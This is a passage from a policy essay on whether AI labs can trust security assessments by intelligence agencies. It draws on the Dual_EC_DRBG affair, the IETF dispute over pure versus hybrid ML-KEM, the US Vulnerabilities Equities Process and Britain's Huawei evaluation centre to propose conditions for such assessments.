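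Most cryptographers did return to working with NIST, whose post-quantum project attracted 82 submissions from 25 countries. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who had served on the review panel, later said that NIST was "doing a good job" in a difficult situation. But turnout is an imperfect measure of trust, because cryptographers had good reason to take part whatever they thought of NIST. Another cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that people all over the world would use an algorithm if NIST picked it. Daniel Bernstein continued to suspect that NIST had a private channel to the NSA.

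A lab could copy the rule on written advice with almost no effort, but hiring people who can judge the advice is harder. Without such staff, a lab can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, which was NIST's position when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

The reforms now face a test. In 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys that came out of the open project. Its design leaves no room for another constant like Dual_EC's Q, because each user generates the main public numbers from a fresh random seed. Cryptographers disagree about whether to use it alone.

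The alternative is a hybrid, in which two computers agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then compute

key = H(first secret, second secret),

where H is a hash function. An eavesdropper needs both secrets, so the connection stays private as long as one of the two methods holds. Google and Cloudflare had protected SIKE in this way when they tried it on real web connections, so breaking SIKE did not expose their users.

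The NSA argues in a slide presentation that a hybrid offers no more protection against quantum computers than ML-KEM alone. It expects web encryption in national security systems to use only ML-KEM-1024, the largest version. The argument is correct about quantum computers, but it leaves out the possibility that someone will find a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. A hybrid would protect against that, and with the usual elliptic curve it adds only 32 bytes to the 1,184-byte key of the medium-sized version, or about 3 percent.

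NSA says in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that it is not dictating to anyone outside national security systems, though it recognises that others may follow its choices. A company that sells to the Pentagon has an obvious reason to follow them. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that national security systems face a deadline of 1 January.

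The argument has mostly taken place in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the web encryption protocol TLS. The IETF approved a hybrid method as a proposed standard in *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), a separate document, describes how to use ML-KEM alone. By October it was waiting for an editor before publication. It is marked "N", which means the IETF has not said whether the method is suitable.

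*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the working group's chairs found no consensus on the standalone document in December 2025, held two more rounds of comment, and declared rough consensus in July 2026. They put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When an official from the European Commission asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis. Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, considers the decision defensible but objects to the secrecy about the count. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, replies to critics that the document only tells people how to use ML-KEM alone if they have chosen to.

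The dispute also involved Dual_EC_DRBG. When a server uses ML-KEM, it draws 32 random bytes, which the visitor's computer recovers. If the server generates them with Dual_EC_DRBG, a malicious visitor who knows d could use them to reconstruct the generator's state and predict other visitors' keys. An earlier version of ML-KEM hashed the bytes first, which would have prevented this. NIST dropped that step because its standard requires an approved random number generator, but Dual_EC_DRBG was itself approved for seven years. Connolly's document now warns about the danger and cites the 2014 experiments on TLS.

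This is a much weaker case against the NSA than Dual_EC_DRBG was. As Ivezic notes, none of the objectors says that ML-KEM is broken. The NSA did not design the algorithm and plans to use it to protect American secrets. The reforms helped, since ML-KEM came from a public process and the NSA has stated its preference openly. But they did not limit the agency's power as a customer, which may also be why Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls.

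People can choose a hybrid of ML-KEM and elliptic curve cryptography because ML-KEM could have an undiscovered flaw, without deciding whether the NSA is honest. The flaws that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 make the hybrid less reassuring, because they may affect its elliptic curve half.

### Would the government have to disclose what it finds?

When an American agency discovers an unknown flaw in a product, it is supposed to submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, dates from November 2017 and gives priority to disclosure. A board from several agencies decides whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw for government use. *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017), a notice from the American privacy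 group EPIC, lists the CIA, FBI, NSA, Homeland Security and Commerce Department among the board's members. If the board chooses to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days "when possible". The NSA serves as secretariat and must produce an annual public report.

A decision to keep a flaw secret can be reopened. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), if an agency discovers malicious activity involving a flaw that the board has considered, the secretariat must begin a new discussion the next business day. A rule like this could have helped Juniper's customers if the NSA had noticed the intruder. But the process is for flaws that the government discovers, and an agency would probably not submit one it had designed.

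The process has large exceptions. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that flaws obtained under non-disclosure agreements can escape review, and that such agreements are reportedly very common. The process also has no basis in statute, so any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen", as policy analyst Andi Wilson pointed out in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017).

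The process would cover only some of what inspectors might find at an AI lab.

| What the inspectors find | Does the process apply? | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| an unknown flaw in a product the lab bought | yes, unless an exception applies | the product's maker, if the board agrees |
| a badly configured server or a weak password | no, because the charter excludes poor configuration | nobody, under this process |
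| an employee with access to the weights who is in debt | no | nobody, under this process |
| a new attack on the mathematics of encryption | probably not, in Soghoian's view | nobody, if he is right |

Even when the board decides to disclose a flaw, it tells the product's maker, and the lab may hear nothing until the maker releases a fix. A lab could also accidentally make things worse by requiring inspectors to sign a confidentiality agreement, because the agency might argue that the agreement exempts their discoveries from review.

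A more promising rule in the charter requires the NSA to bring to the board any flaw reported in government-built products it has certified. The government could extend this duty to companies that the NSA certifies, but the board could still vote to keep a flaw secret. A lab would do better to require by contract that inspectors report everything they find directly to the lab.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

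Britain has tried having a signals intelligence agency supervise the testing without carrying it out. In 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the source code of equipment used in British networks.

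A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, which first met in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecommunications companies that bought Huawei's equipment. Accountants checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published an annual report.

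In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. Its 2019 report repeated this and found no material progress on the problems it had raised. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions. More seriously, the centre could not generally confirm that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too inconsistent. The board did not blame the defects on the Chinese state. In 2020 the government ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions would force Huawei to use parts that Britain could not vouch for.

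The model has three features worth copying. The buyers sat on the board, the board published bad news, and it stated how much confidence readers should have instead of passing or failing the company. Similar scrutiny might have exposed the weakness in Juniper's firewalls, because an evaluator comparing two versions of the code could have asked why Q had changed.

But the British scheme did not test whether an agency would disclose a weakness it wanted to keep. GCHQ had little to gain from flaws in the networks Britain depended on, but it could have gained from flaws in the same equipment abroad. The public reports did not describe individual vulnerabilities in enough detail for a foreign buyer to check for them. Documents leaked by Snowden showed that the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, had broken into Huawei's servers.

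An AI lab could fund a similar centre and have its own vetted employees do most of the tests. The lab would then have the findings before the agency did, but the team might lack a state's skills. A lab's network also changes every day, so an annual report would go out of date much faster than one on a telephone exchange.

### Terms for assessing an AI lab

These cases suggest five conditions that a lab, or its customers, could demand before relying on an agency's assessment.

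| Condition | Past failure it addresses | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| public criteria | the NSA's unexplained choice of Q | the criteria may omit an attack that only the agency knows |
| full findings to the lab by a fixed date | Crypto AG managers overruling engineers who found weaknesses | the agency may leave something out |
| no retained access | the CIA and BND continuing to read messages from machines they had sold | inspectors remember what they saw |
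| freedom to go beyond the advice | products losing FIPS validation if they used their own points | a large government customer can still apply pressure |
| a second assessor with different interests | customers being reassured by each other's contracts with Crypto AG | both assessors may miss the same weakness |

The criteria can be public even if the results are not. They could specify how many people may copy the weights, how quickly the lab must notice an intruder, and which grade of attacker the testers imitate. Without such details, a customer can't tell whether two certified labs met the same standard.

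A reasonable deadline for reporting findings to the lab would be seven business days, the target for disclosure in the equities process. Urgent findings should reach the lab the same day. The testers should send their report directly to the lab and include the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that the lab can compare it with its own logs. If the logs show that someone spent three days on a server missing from the report, the lab can ask why.

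To end the agency's access, the lab should delete the testers' accounts, replace every password and key they could have seen, and rebuild any machine they controlled. The lab can do all of this itself. It can also forbid the agency to pass the findings to the staff who intercept communications, but it has to trust the agency to comply.

Labs need the freedom to go further because NIST's advice on Dual_EC_DRBG in effect penalized caution. A lab should be able to use a hybrid where the agency recommends ML-KEM alone, or avoid a recommended product, without losing its certificate. It should only have to show that its alternative is at least as strong against the attacks in the public criteria.

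Choosing the second assessor is difficult. For the separate task of judging models' hacking abilities, the Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, which would not depend on money from AI developers. These centres would be less independent of the government than of the labs. The Federation notes that they already work with the agencies that run the present scheme, and one centre it suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does research for the NSA. GCHQ would also be a poor choice because it shares intelligence with the NSA. A firm hired by a group of foreign customers would have better incentives. The lab could give that firm access only to the systems that hold customers' documents, and not to the weights.

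Two teams that work separately can also reveal roughly how much each has missed. Suppose the agency reports 20 weaknesses and the second team reports 15, with 12 on both lists. The agency has found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 percent. If it found 80 percent of all the weaknesses, the total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The two lists contain 23 different weaknesses between them, so about two remain undiscovered. The lab should also look at where the lists differ. If the agency reported only one of the second team's four findings about remote access but all 11 of its other findings, the lab would have good reason to check its logs. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated, and it can't count weaknesses that only the agency can see. As in the example with invented numbers, such weaknesses can make an independent tester almost as uninformative as a dishonest one.

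### What secrecy makes impossible to verify

Even if an agency accepted all these conditions, outsiders could not tell whether it had failed to report a weakness it already knew about. They also could not confirm that the agency had destroyed its notes, kept the findings from its interception staff, or submitted every eligible flaw to the equities board.

Letting more people see the classified evidence would help only partly. According to Soghoian, the people who know about the encryption flaws of December 2026 are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. A second assessor with a security clearance could likewise see that a certificate was misleading but be forbidden to tell the customers who relied on it. Official overseers can demand explanations in private, but they depend on what the agency chooses to tell them, as Swiss ministers found with Crypto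 AG and Senator Wyden with Juniper.
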